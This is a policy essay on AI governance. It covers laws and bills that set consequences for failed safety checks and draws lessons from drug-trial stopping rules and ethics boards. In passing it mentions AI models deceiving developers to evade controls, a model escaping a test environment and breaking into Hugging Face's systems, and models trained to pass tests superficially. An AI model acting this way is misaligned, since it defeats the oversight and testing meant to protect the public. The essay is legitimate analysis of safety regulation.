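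Before relying on a company's policy, an auditor should find out which document the company uses to comply with the law. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations. California may therefore be unable to enforce a promise in the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

A developer can also weaken its framework without permission, even after a failed check. If the change is material, SB 53 requires the developer to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer has followed its framework, so ignoring a rule without saying so is riskier than publishing a change to it.

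Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The deadline is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. A failed test usually doesn't count as an incident. For example, a model deceiving its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out deception and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Bad results for internal models may still reach the state through the catastrophic risk summaries that developers submit, normally every three months.

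New York's RAISE Act originally went further. As the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), it prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor agreed to sign the bill in return for amendments that removed both the ban and a requirement for annual independent audits. The legislature passed these amendments in early 2026.

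The remaining provisions closely resemble the Californian law. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish a framework and comply with it, according to MultiState's *AI Policy Overview*. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, an insurance industry guide, adds that the state attorney general enforces the law and that private citizens cannot sue under it.

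In the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Atleson called the original Act's duties "fundamentally different" from a requirement to describe risks. For example, suppose the developer of the hypothetical hacking model from earlier had promised only that a committee would consider appropriate measures, and released the model without the planned safeguards. The attorney general could have argued under the original Act that the release was itself unlawful because the risk was unreasonable, but under the amended Act has to show that the developer broke its framework or another duty, such as reporting.

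Under the old standard, a developer might have had to guess what "unreasonable" meant, because the word is hard to define before a court has ruled on it. But the standard was also the only part of the Act that could have stopped a company whose own policy was weak.

Illinois restored the audit requirement in SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. Audits should make it harder for a company to ignore its own framework unnoticed. They help less when the framework requires nothing after a failed check, because the company can follow it and still release the model.

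### Rules for other AI systems range from recall to publication

The AI Act works much like product-safety law for high-risk systems, including AI used in areas like hiring, credit and education or built into products such as medical devices. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system does not conform to the Act must immediately act to correct the system, to "withdraw it, to disable it, or to recall it, as appropriate".

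"Reason to consider" is a low bar. An internal test showing that a hiring system is much less accurate than documented could be enough, even if nobody has complained. If an employer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the employer must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

If the provider doesn't act, a national market surveillance authority can order it to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If that fails, the authority can prohibit or restrict the system. Under Article 82, a provider may have to fix or recall a system that presents a risk even if it meets all the Act's requirements.

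The AI Act of 2024 set its duties to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that certain other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The current consolidated text of the Act shows which dates apply. They matter because the right to demand a recall is of little use until the duties it enforces apply.

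Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to stop using a "high-impact" AI function if they cannot bring it into compliance. AI is high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum gave them a year to put these practices in place.

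An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these requirements for a particular system. The officer must decide in writing that meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency tracks its waivers and reports them to the budget office.

The officer works for the agency that wants to use the system, so the decision isn't independent. But each waiver covers a named system and is recorded with a reason. A reviewer can therefore count the agency's waivers and ask why one has lasted for years, which is harder to do under most companies' exception clauses.

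New York City's Local Law 144 sets no consequence for a bad result on the bias audit it requires. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 20% of women, the ratio for women is 0.5.

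The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish the 0.5 and keep using the tool. Under this law, the city can fine an employer for skipping the audit, the publication or the notice to candidates, but not for a low ratio. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and a rejected candidate could use the published figure in a lawsuit. That risk may help deter employers from using biased tools, but it also gives them a reason to argue that their software falls outside the audit law.

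China uses numerical pass marks. A company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A technical document from 2024, TC260-003, sets out what the assessment should cover, and a national standard followed in 2025. The 2024 document calls for three tests of a model's answers:

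- From a bank of at least 2,000 questions, testers pick at least 1,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- From questions that the model should refuse, testers pick at least 300, and it must refuse at least 95% of them.
- From questions that the model should answer, testers pick at least 300, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them.

The third test prevents a company from passing the second by making its model refuse nearly everything. Anyone writing a rule about refusals could usefully include both tests. In practice, a company that misses the required scores has to improve its model and test again before it can complete the registration and launch.

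The tests mostly check the content of answers, including political content that the Chinese government forbids, so passing them is weak evidence that a model cannot help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The generative AI rules also do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China.

| Rule | What follows a bad result | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
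| EU code of practice | The company stops, adds safeguards and reassesses if it judges the risk unacceptable | The Commission, through the AI Act |
| AI Act, most capable models | The Commission can request safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission, with fines |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Whatever the developer's own framework requires | State attorneys general |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls the system | National market surveillance authorities |
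| Memorandum M-25-21 | The agency stops the use, unless its AI officer grants a waiver | The agency, which reports to the budget office |
| Local Law 144 | The employer publishes the result | New York City, but only for breaches of the audit, publication and notice duties |
| China's registration rules | The company repairs the model and tests again before launch | Cyberspace Administration of China |

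### Government testers cannot block a release

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test advanced models, often before release. Neither has the legal power to stop a developer from releasing a model that performs badly. The experts who drafted the EU's safety chapter praised the British institute's recruitment but noted that the institute "does not even have regulation to enforce". The American centre is part of the Commerce Department and tests models by agreement with their developers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported in June that a House committee had advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, so the centre had no statute of its own at that time.

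A developer can still choose to make a release depend on a tester's findings. If the developer promised in its framework not to release a model until the British institute had tried and failed to break the safeguards, releasing it without that result would violate the framework, and California's attorney general could sue under SB 53. The institute would gain no new powers, but the developer's promise would give its finding legal consequences. The promise would need to name the tester and define what counts as a failure.

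The latest federal agreement with developers is also voluntary. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The commitments cover internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force. Until it does, a company that fails one of these audits has to do only what its own policy and existing laws require.

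### Bills in Congress would let the government block a model

The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. According to Obernolte's office (2026), a developer's duties under the bill would depend on its size and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee in September. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

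Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office. The secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, based on a preliminary determination.

According to PolicyRisk, which summarises legislation, a provisional order lasts about 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with the option of renewal. Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day, or about $300 million for a single violation lasting a month. Wilful violations could also bring up to ten years in prison.

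These time limits put the burden on the government rather than the developer. A halt under the FRONTIER Act ends when the order expires unless the government renews it, while a halt under the EU code lasts until the developer has determined that the risk is acceptable. The limits protect developers from an official who blocks a model and then forgets about it, or who never wanted it released. But they could let a developer wait out an order without fixing anything if the department were slow or had too little evidence.

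The government would learn about many more problems than it could act on. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident that developers would have to report need not involve any harm: unauthorised access to model weights, loss of control of a model, and a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, except in a test designed to elicit such deception. So a model's escape from a test environment would probably lead to a report, but not to a halt unless the secretary also found an imminent catastrophic risk.

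Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act after one of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the draft would let the government block a model if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model.

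In Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the procedure looks even harder for the government, which would have to make its own detailed case, separate from any independent evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm an order would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

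| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Required finding | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk above set levels of harm, from one of three named sources |
| Independent evaluators | Need a licence | Certify themselves and register with the department |
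| State laws on frontier AI | Largely overrides them | Largely overrides them, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |

The evaluators' reports could provide the early evidence for an order. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, and the developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the least demanding audit at the lowest price. A developer choosing among them would have little reason to hire the one most likely to find a problem.

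Hashim acknowledges that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including security and failures of containment. The dispute is mainly about whom to trust with the power to order a halt. A court hearing protects a company from a government that might use safety as a pretext for punishing it. Hashim thinks fear of such punishment explains the draft, since the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic. But a hearing also delays the halt when the danger is supposed to be imminent. The FRONTIER Act lets the secretary act first and limits how long the order lasts. That seems the better way to handle an emergency, provided that developers can challenge an order quickly.

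Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He added that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law, in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Neither text would make a failed check enough for a halt, because both powers are for emergencies. A score of 54% on a set of hacking challenges shows that a model is dangerous in the wrong hands, but not that a catastrophe is imminent. Without an emergency, a developer with a bad test result would still be following its own policy. The FRONTIER Act would also override most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the federal duties replacing them would need to be at least as strong.

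The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would create an emergency power to order measures after certain incidents, such as suspending a system, shutting it down, or moving operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The bill also recognises that such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. Anyone writing a rule for a widely used model faces the same problem, because a hospital or power company may be relying on the model by the time a check fails.

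The other, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, comes closer to a licence. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a certain level of computing power would have to take part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme. They could not deploy a model without complying, and violators would face steep daily fines. The bill's effect depends on what compliance means. If a developer only has to submit its model and hand over information, it could deploy the model even after a terrible result. To prevent that, the law would have to require a pass as well as participation.

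In November, Anthropic's chief executive published a broader plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies with access like that of employees, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier of development. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. This appears to conflict with the October draft's limits on the states. Amodei also opposed letting companies escape liability for harm simply because they had complied with AI legislation.

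The speed limit would make a developer wait before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives the proposed legal minimum as 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. The wait would apply to every new frontier model, so it would begin without anyone having to prove that a check had failed. It would give evaluators time to find a problem, but the law would also need to specify what happens if they find one just before the wait ends.

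## Deciding when to stop and how often to retest, from drug trials

Medical researchers have long had to plan for a bad result partway through an experiment. In a randomised drug trial, they assign patients by chance to get either the new drug or a placebo or the usual treatment, then compare the two groups. The trial's sponsor, usually a drug company or a public funder, often plans interim analyses, which are checks on the results so far. Before any results arrive, statisticians write down stopping limits, the results that would justify ending the trial early.

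Some limits for stopping a trial are simple. The protocol for a bowel cancer trial, *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC*, sets the first analysis after 80 patients. The trial ends there if fewer than half of the experimental group complete their surgery, or if that group's rate of major complications is at least 20% higher than the comparison group's. Other limits have to allow for chance, which is harder when researchers check the results more than once.

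### Repeated looks cause false alarms

Even if a drug has no effect, the treated group will do slightly better or worse than the comparison group by chance. Statisticians measure this gap in standard errors, where one standard error is roughly the typical size of a gap that chance alone produces. If researchers look only once, at the end of the trial, and count any gap of more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction as an effect, they will raise a false alarm in 5% of trials of drugs that have no effect.

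If researchers testing a useless drug check the results five times and stop as soon as the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, they have about a 14% chance of a false alarm, nearly three times the intended 5%. Five separate trials would have a 23% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). The chance is lower within one trial because the checks overlap, with each including all the earlier patients. In simulations, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found false alarm rates above 8% with two checks and 11% with four. Researchers who could keep adding patients and checking forever would eventually get a false alarm from any useless drug.

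The standard remedy is to set a stricter threshold for each look at the data, so that the chance of a false alarm across all the looks stays at 5%. Two methods from the 1970s do this in different ways.

If a trial's results arrive in five equal batches and the drug has no effect, each batch adds a random amount to a running total, with an average of zero and a typical size of one. After k batches, the typical size of the total is √k rather than k, because the random amounts partly cancel out. Dividing the total by √k gives the gap in standard errors.

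Stuart Pocock's method uses the same limit, in standard errors, at every look. For five looks, it raises the limit from 1.96 to 2.41, which lowers the chance of crossing it at least once to 5%.

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming instead kept the limit on the running total constant. With five looks, that limit is 4.56. Measured in standard errors, it falls from 4.56 at the first look to 4.56 ÷ √5, or 2.04, at the last. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) gives the limit in standard errors at look k out of K as the final limit multiplied by √(K/k).

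| Look | Share of the data | Pocock limit (p-value) | O'Brien-Fleming limit (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 (0.016) | 4.56 (0.000005) |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 (0.016) | 3.23 (0.0013) |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.63 (0.008) |
| 4 | 80% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.28 (0.023) |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 (0.016) | 2.04 (0.041) |

The p-value is the chance that a single look at the data would show a gap between the groups at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing. Pocock's limits make it easier to stop early, but a trial that runs to the end needs stronger evidence than a trial with a single look. O'Brien-Fleming limits almost rule out stopping at the first look and leave the final limit close to the usual 1.96 standard errors.

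The choice of method can change whether a trial stops. *Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* applied both methods to a completed trial in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. When two-thirds of the required events had occurred, the trial would have continued under the O'Brien-Fleming plan but ended as unlikely to succeed under the Pocock plan. The treatment's measured effect was almost the same in both analyses. Researchers who chose their method after seeing the data could therefore pick the one that gave the decision they wanted.

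Both methods assume a known number of evenly spaced looks. Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed this in 1983 by having researchers decide in advance how much of the 5% false-alarm risk they may use by the time a given share of the data has arrived. The researchers can then add or move a look without exceeding 5%. A cruder solution is to set a limit so strict that the number of looks hardly matters. The monitoring committee for *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)*, a stroke trial, worked on the principle that a gap of at least three standard errors might be needed to stop the trial. A gap that large arises by chance about 0.27% of the time, so even five looks would cause a false alarm in at most 1.4% of trials.

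### Stopping for harm takes less proof than stopping for benefit

Strict limits mainly protect future patients from a drug that only appeared to work. They are less suitable when the concern is harm, because people in the trial may be getting hurt while researchers wait for certainty. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), says it is usually appropriate to require less proof of harm than of benefit before ending a trial. An exception is when the drug also seems to help, since researchers may then need to measure the harm precisely to weigh it against the benefit.

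The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) found harm that few people expected. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors had been prescribing drugs to suppress them. The organisers first checked whether a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patients it worked for to take the drug or a placebo. They planned to include 4,400 patients and designed the main statistical test to detect only a benefit.

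According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The drugs made patients 2.5 times as likely to die, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.5. The gap is about 3.9 standard errors, which crosses every limit in the table except O'Brien and Fleming's at the first look. The organisers stopped giving both drugs in 1989. The final count, reported in NEJM Journal Watch, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

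*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how the researchers halted only part of the testing and continued with a third drug, moricizine, under a new protocol meant to recruit higher-risk patients. They stopped that trial too, in 1991, after moricizine caused extra deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

Every patient in the comparison had passed a test showing that the drug suppressed their irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign. The drugs still increased deaths, which the test did not measure. An AI model's refusal rate is a similarly indirect measure of the harm that a developer wants to prevent.

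One trial in the Women's Health Initiative, a large US programme, gave 16,608 women combined hormone therapy or a placebo. The researchers had planned specific monitoring for breast cancer. At the tenth interim analysis, on 31 May 2002, the increase in breast cancer was 3.19 standard errors, above a limit of 2.32. The monitoring board also checked whether benefits elsewhere outweighed the cancers, using a combined index of serious outcomes that included heart disease, strokes and hip fractures. The index also indicated overall harm.

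The trial stopped after an average of 5.2 years instead of the planned 8.5. For every 10,000 women treated for a year, there were eight more cases of invasive breast cancer, eight more strokes, eight more blood clots in the lungs and seven more cases of coronary heart disease. There were six fewer bowel cancers and five fewer hip fractures. These are small risks for any one woman, but the trial was testing whether healthy women should take hormones for years to prevent disease. A separate trial of oestrogen alone continued until 2004.

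In small early trials, researchers can't wait for events to reach a statistical limit, so a single event has to be enough to stop the trial. In January 2016 the French company Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474, a drug developed by the Portuguese company Bial, on healthy volunteers in Rennes. Six people in one group were taking 50 mg a day. One of them fell ill and went to hospital on the evening of 10 January. The next morning, staff gave the other five another dose. The volunteer in hospital died a week later, and four of the other five developed neurological symptoms.

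French health inspectors criticised Biotrial for continuing without first finding out how the volunteer in hospital was doing. Revised European guidance in 2017 advised stopping an early trial after one serious reaction that the drug may have caused. When every serious illness automatically pauses dosing, someone has to justify continuing, rather than having to intervene to prevent the next scheduled dose. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alarms during training shifts the burden in the same way.

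### A trial can also stop because it is unlikely to succeed

Researchers stop a trial for futility when it has little chance of showing a benefit even if it runs to the end. They often estimate this chance using conditional power. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* (Walter, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives 10% to 15% as a typical cut-off when researchers assume the drug works as well as they originally hoped.

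The assumption about how the remaining patients will respond can decide whether a trial should stop. Suppose a trial was designed to have a 90% chance of detecting the expected benefit, but halfway through, the treated group is ahead by only half a standard error. If the remaining patients respond like those so far, the trial has about a 4% chance of success. If the drug does have the expected benefit and the early results were bad luck, the chance is about 51%. The same data can therefore support either stopping or continuing, so the stopping rule has to specify the assumption as well as the cut-off.

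Aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, shows the trouble a futility decision can cause. Its developer, Biogen, stopped two trials of the same design in March 2019, after a futility analysis put their chances of success below the planned threshold of 20%. The analysis assumed that the drug worked about equally well in both trials. In October, Biogen announced results from a larger dataset, which included data collected after the analysis's cut-off date. The high dose had slowed patients' decline by 22% compared with placebo in one trial, but in the other, patients on the high dose declined 2% more than those on placebo.

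The FDA's outside advisers voted heavily against the evidence for aducanumab in November 2020. The agency approved the drug anyway in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency judged that this was reasonably likely to help patients. It required another trial to confirm the benefit. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, saying it was moving resources to other treatments.

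It's still unclear whether the futility rule stopped a successful trial early or the new analysis made an ineffective drug look effective. Either way, a company that can pick the better of two trials after seeing both will succeed more often than its drugs' effectiveness justifies. The stopping plan would have been more useful if it had specified what Biogen should conclude from conflicting results.

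Futility limits may be binding or non-binding. With a binding limit, statisticians assume that the trial will stop if it crosses the limit. Stopping removes some trials that might have produced a false success later, so the statisticians can slightly relax the limit for declaring a benefit. If the sponsor then continues past the futility limit, the risk of a false success rises above the promised level. With a non-binding limit, statisticians calculate that risk as if the futility limit did not exist, so the sponsor can continue without raising the risk above the promised level. *An introduction to group sequential methods* (2023) describes non-binding limits as arguably more common.

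An AI developer that keeps the right to override a limit should likewise not rely on that limit in its safety argument. If managers are allowed to release a model that failed a check, having the check is not evidence that every released model passed it.

### The monitoring committee advises and the sponsor decides

Many large trials have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside doctors and statisticians who examine the results as they come in. The sponsor sets up the committee and pays its members, but the FDA recommends that they have no other ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. It also advises against choosing people known to have strong views on the treatment.

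The committee works under a written charter, which the FDA wants every member to agree to before any interim analysis and ideally before the first patient joins. The charter sets out:

- the questions the committee must answer and the recommendations it can make
- when it meets, how many members must attend and how it can call an extra meeting
- which analyses it will receive and who prepares them
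- who may see the results, and how everyone else will be kept from seeing them
- how members join, leave or declare a conflict of interest

Normally, only the committee and the statisticians who serve it see how the two groups compare. If the sponsor knew its drug was narrowly failing, it might change the trial's main measure of success or the kind of patient it recruits. A sponsor that hasn't seen the comparison can also change the trial for other reasons without anyone suspecting that the results influenced the decision.

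After each review, the committee can recommend continuing, changing the trial, suspending recruitment until it resolves a question, or stopping. It usually recommends continuing. *The use of interim data and Data Monitoring Committee recommendations* reports that, of 586 trials with interim analyses, 53 stopped early for benefit, 22 for harm and 28 for futility. A committee member interviewed for *You have to keep your nerve on a DMC*, a study of trials in newborn intensive care, said that nine out of ten trials are straightforward and the tenth is difficult.

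Under the FDA's draft guidance, the committee only makes recommendations, and the sponsor can reject them. *Raloxifene augmentation in men and women with a schizophrenia spectrum disorder*, a trial protocol, requires a sponsor that doesn't follow the advice in full to send that advice, with written reasons for not following it, to the ethics board that reviews the trial. Slides from EFSPI (2025), a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, describe a last stage for unresolved disputes. The committee meets outside experts and senior managers who have the power to decide but no role in the trial, and they try to reach a joint decision. An AI developer could adopt both practices without giving up the final decision.

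An independent committee still depends on the sponsor for data and money. *The BRAIN TRIAL* (Shakur, Andrews and colleagues, 2009) describes a test of the drug anatibant in patients with head injuries. The researchers set no formal stopping limits because they couldn't predict which harms might appear. In November 2007, after reviewing results from 140 patients, the monitoring board raised safety concerns and the trial's steering committee suspended recruitment.

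The sponsor, Xytis, was soon in a legal dispute with the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, which ran the trial. The High Court granted an injunction that barred the steering committee and the monitoring board from recommending an end to the trial, then lifted it in March 2008. Xytis had also obtained the code showing who had received the drug and analysed the results itself three times. The board didn't get to review the full data until June, when the trial had been on hold for seven months. It recommended restarting. The trial ended after its funding was withdrawn, with 228 of the planned 400 patients, too few to show whether the drug was safe. A charter for an AI safety committee should therefore guarantee the committee access to the data and protect its right to give unwelcome advice.

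### The sponsor cannot waive a clinical hold

The FDA can also stop a trial directly. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) defines a clinical hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one that is under way. Other FDA messages to sponsors about a trial are "solely advisory" unless a hold accompanies them.

During a clinical hold, no new patients may receive the drug, and those already taking it must usually stop. The FDA may let some continue if the likely benefit to them outweighs the risk, according to *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024), a guide from the US National Institutes of Health. A rule for halting an AI model that people already depend on could include a similar exception.

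Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, the FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold. In the FDA's experience, this resolves most potential holds, especially those over inadequate monitoring of patients. If talks fail, the following deadlines apply:

| Event | Deadline or consequence |
|---|---|
| The FDA imposes a hold, sometimes by telephone | It must explain the reasons in writing within 30 days |
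| The sponsor answers every issue in the hold order | The FDA must reply in writing within 30 calendar days |
| The hold remains unresolved for more than a year | The FDA may make the drug's trial application inactive |

The requirement that the FDA reply within 30 days became law in 1997, according to the Federal Register (1998). It protects sponsors against the FDA leaving their response unread. But a sponsor still needs the FDA's permission to resume, even if the reply is late, whereas an AI developer under the proposed FRONTIER Act could resume once the order expired. The 30 days start only when the sponsor has submitted a complete response, which gives it a good reason to fix the problem quickly.

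### Many trials stop without following a written limit

Studies of real trials suggest that stopping rules are less common than the statistical literature implies. *An analysis of protocols and publications* (Stegert, Kasenda and colleagues, 2016) examined 894 trials that ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada approved between 2000 and 2003. Only 17% of the protocols contained a stopping rule. Of the 46 trials that ended early for benefit or futility, 37 (80%) did so outside any planned analysis or rule that matched the reason.

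Most of these sponsors had no suitable rule to break. The trials also predate much of the official guidance on monitoring committees, so current practice may be better. Walter and colleagues looked at 52 trials that stopped for futility, most of them reported from 2010 onwards, and found 58% had not defined a stopping rule in advance. Where they could calculate the chance of success, it was usually low, so most of the decisions to stop were probably reasonable. Investigators stopped 30 of the trials on the advice of a monitoring board. For 15, the published report had no explanation of who made the decision.

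Missing records make it hard to tell whether researchers followed their own rules. *An Investigation of the Shortcomings of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Stevely, Dimairo and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 68 trials designed around planned interim analyses. Three reported departing from their plan. For 41 others (60%), the reviewers couldn't check because they had no access to the protocol and its amendments. These figures don't show how often sponsors reject a committee's advice. To make that measurable for AI, a developer would have to publish its rule before the test and keep the original available after any change.

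### Retesting a model until it passes

A drug company that keeps looking for a benefit will eventually find one by luck, and an AI developer that keeps retesting a model can get a pass in the same way. Suppose an unsafe model passes a noisy test 20% of the time. The chance that it fails five independent attempts is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the developer has about a 67% chance of getting at least one pass without making the model any safer.

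This can happen even when everyone is honest. An engineer might find a fault in the scoring software after the first failure, and someone might object after the second that the prompts were unclear. Each reason for a rerun may be sound, but the team is unlikely to look as hard for faults in a test that the model has just passed.

The developer can prevent this by deciding before the first attempt how many attempts to make and how to combine the results. If the model has to pass at least three out of five, the unsafe model's chance of success falls from 67% to about 6%. A safe model that passes each attempt 90% of the time would still succeed about 99% of the time. The system card should report all five results, since a reader who sees only a pass can't tell how many failures came before it.

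Drug trials also suggest treating good and bad results differently. One serious illness can be enough to pause an early trial, and one serious failure can likewise be enough to pause a release while the developer investigates. A single pass afterwards is much weaker grounds for resuming the release than the failure was for pausing it.

The comparison with drug trials is limited because a drug stays the same throughout a trial, while a developer can alter a model between tests. If engineers have really repaired the model, it would be unfair to count the old version's failures against the new one. But it is hard to tell a real repair from a change made as an excuse to reset the count. A developer that trains the model on the questions it failed may teach it to pass that test and little else, so a retest after a repair needs questions that the engineers haven't seen.

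The 67% figure also depends on the attempts being independent. If the model gets the same questions each time and answers them similarly, its chance of at least one pass stays closer to 20%. If the developer adjusts the model between attempts to suit the test, the chance could be well above 67%.

A trial also has a comparison group, which most AI safety tests lack. In CAST, the 22 deaths on placebo showed how many patients would have died without the drugs. Without that figure, the monitoring board would have struggled to separate the drugs' effects from those of the patients' heart disease. A test of whether a model deceives its users has no placebo, so the developer has to decide how much deception is too much. Some tests of dangerous capabilities can have a comparison group. For example, researchers can randomly assign novices to plan a laboratory task with or without a model's help. A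 developer can also compare a new model with its previous one, but that measures only the change between them, so it allows risk creep.

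## Deciding who may stop work, from research ethics boards

An institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research on people to protect the participants' rights and welfare, can order a drug trial to stop, whereas the trial's monitoring committee can only advise the sponsor to stop it. In 1974, Congress made IRBs compulsory for research funded by the US health department, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes. The law followed the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers observed syphilis in Black men for decades without offering them penicillin.

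The Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional Review Boards*, which covers trials of drugs and medical devices, requires a board to have at least five members. They must include a scientist, someone whose main concerns are not scientific, and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project can't help review it, except to give the board information it asks for.

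The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and must review approved studies at least once a year. It can also suspend or terminate its approval if the researchers are not following its requirements or if the study "has been associated with unexpected serious harm" to participants. Because the harm need only be associated with the study, the board can act before anyone has proved the cause. *Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research* (45 CFR 46.113) gives boards this power over research that the health department funds, and 21 CFR 56.113 does the same for trials that the FDA regulates.

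A board that suspends a study must state its reasons and promptly report the decision to the researcher, the institution's officials and the head of the federal agency concerned. Because the report goes outside the institution, its officials would find it hard to reverse the decision quietly. A board that rejects a new study must also let the researcher respond, but the suspension rule doesn't require this, presumably so that boards can act quickly.

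### Officials can refuse a study but cannot approve one alone

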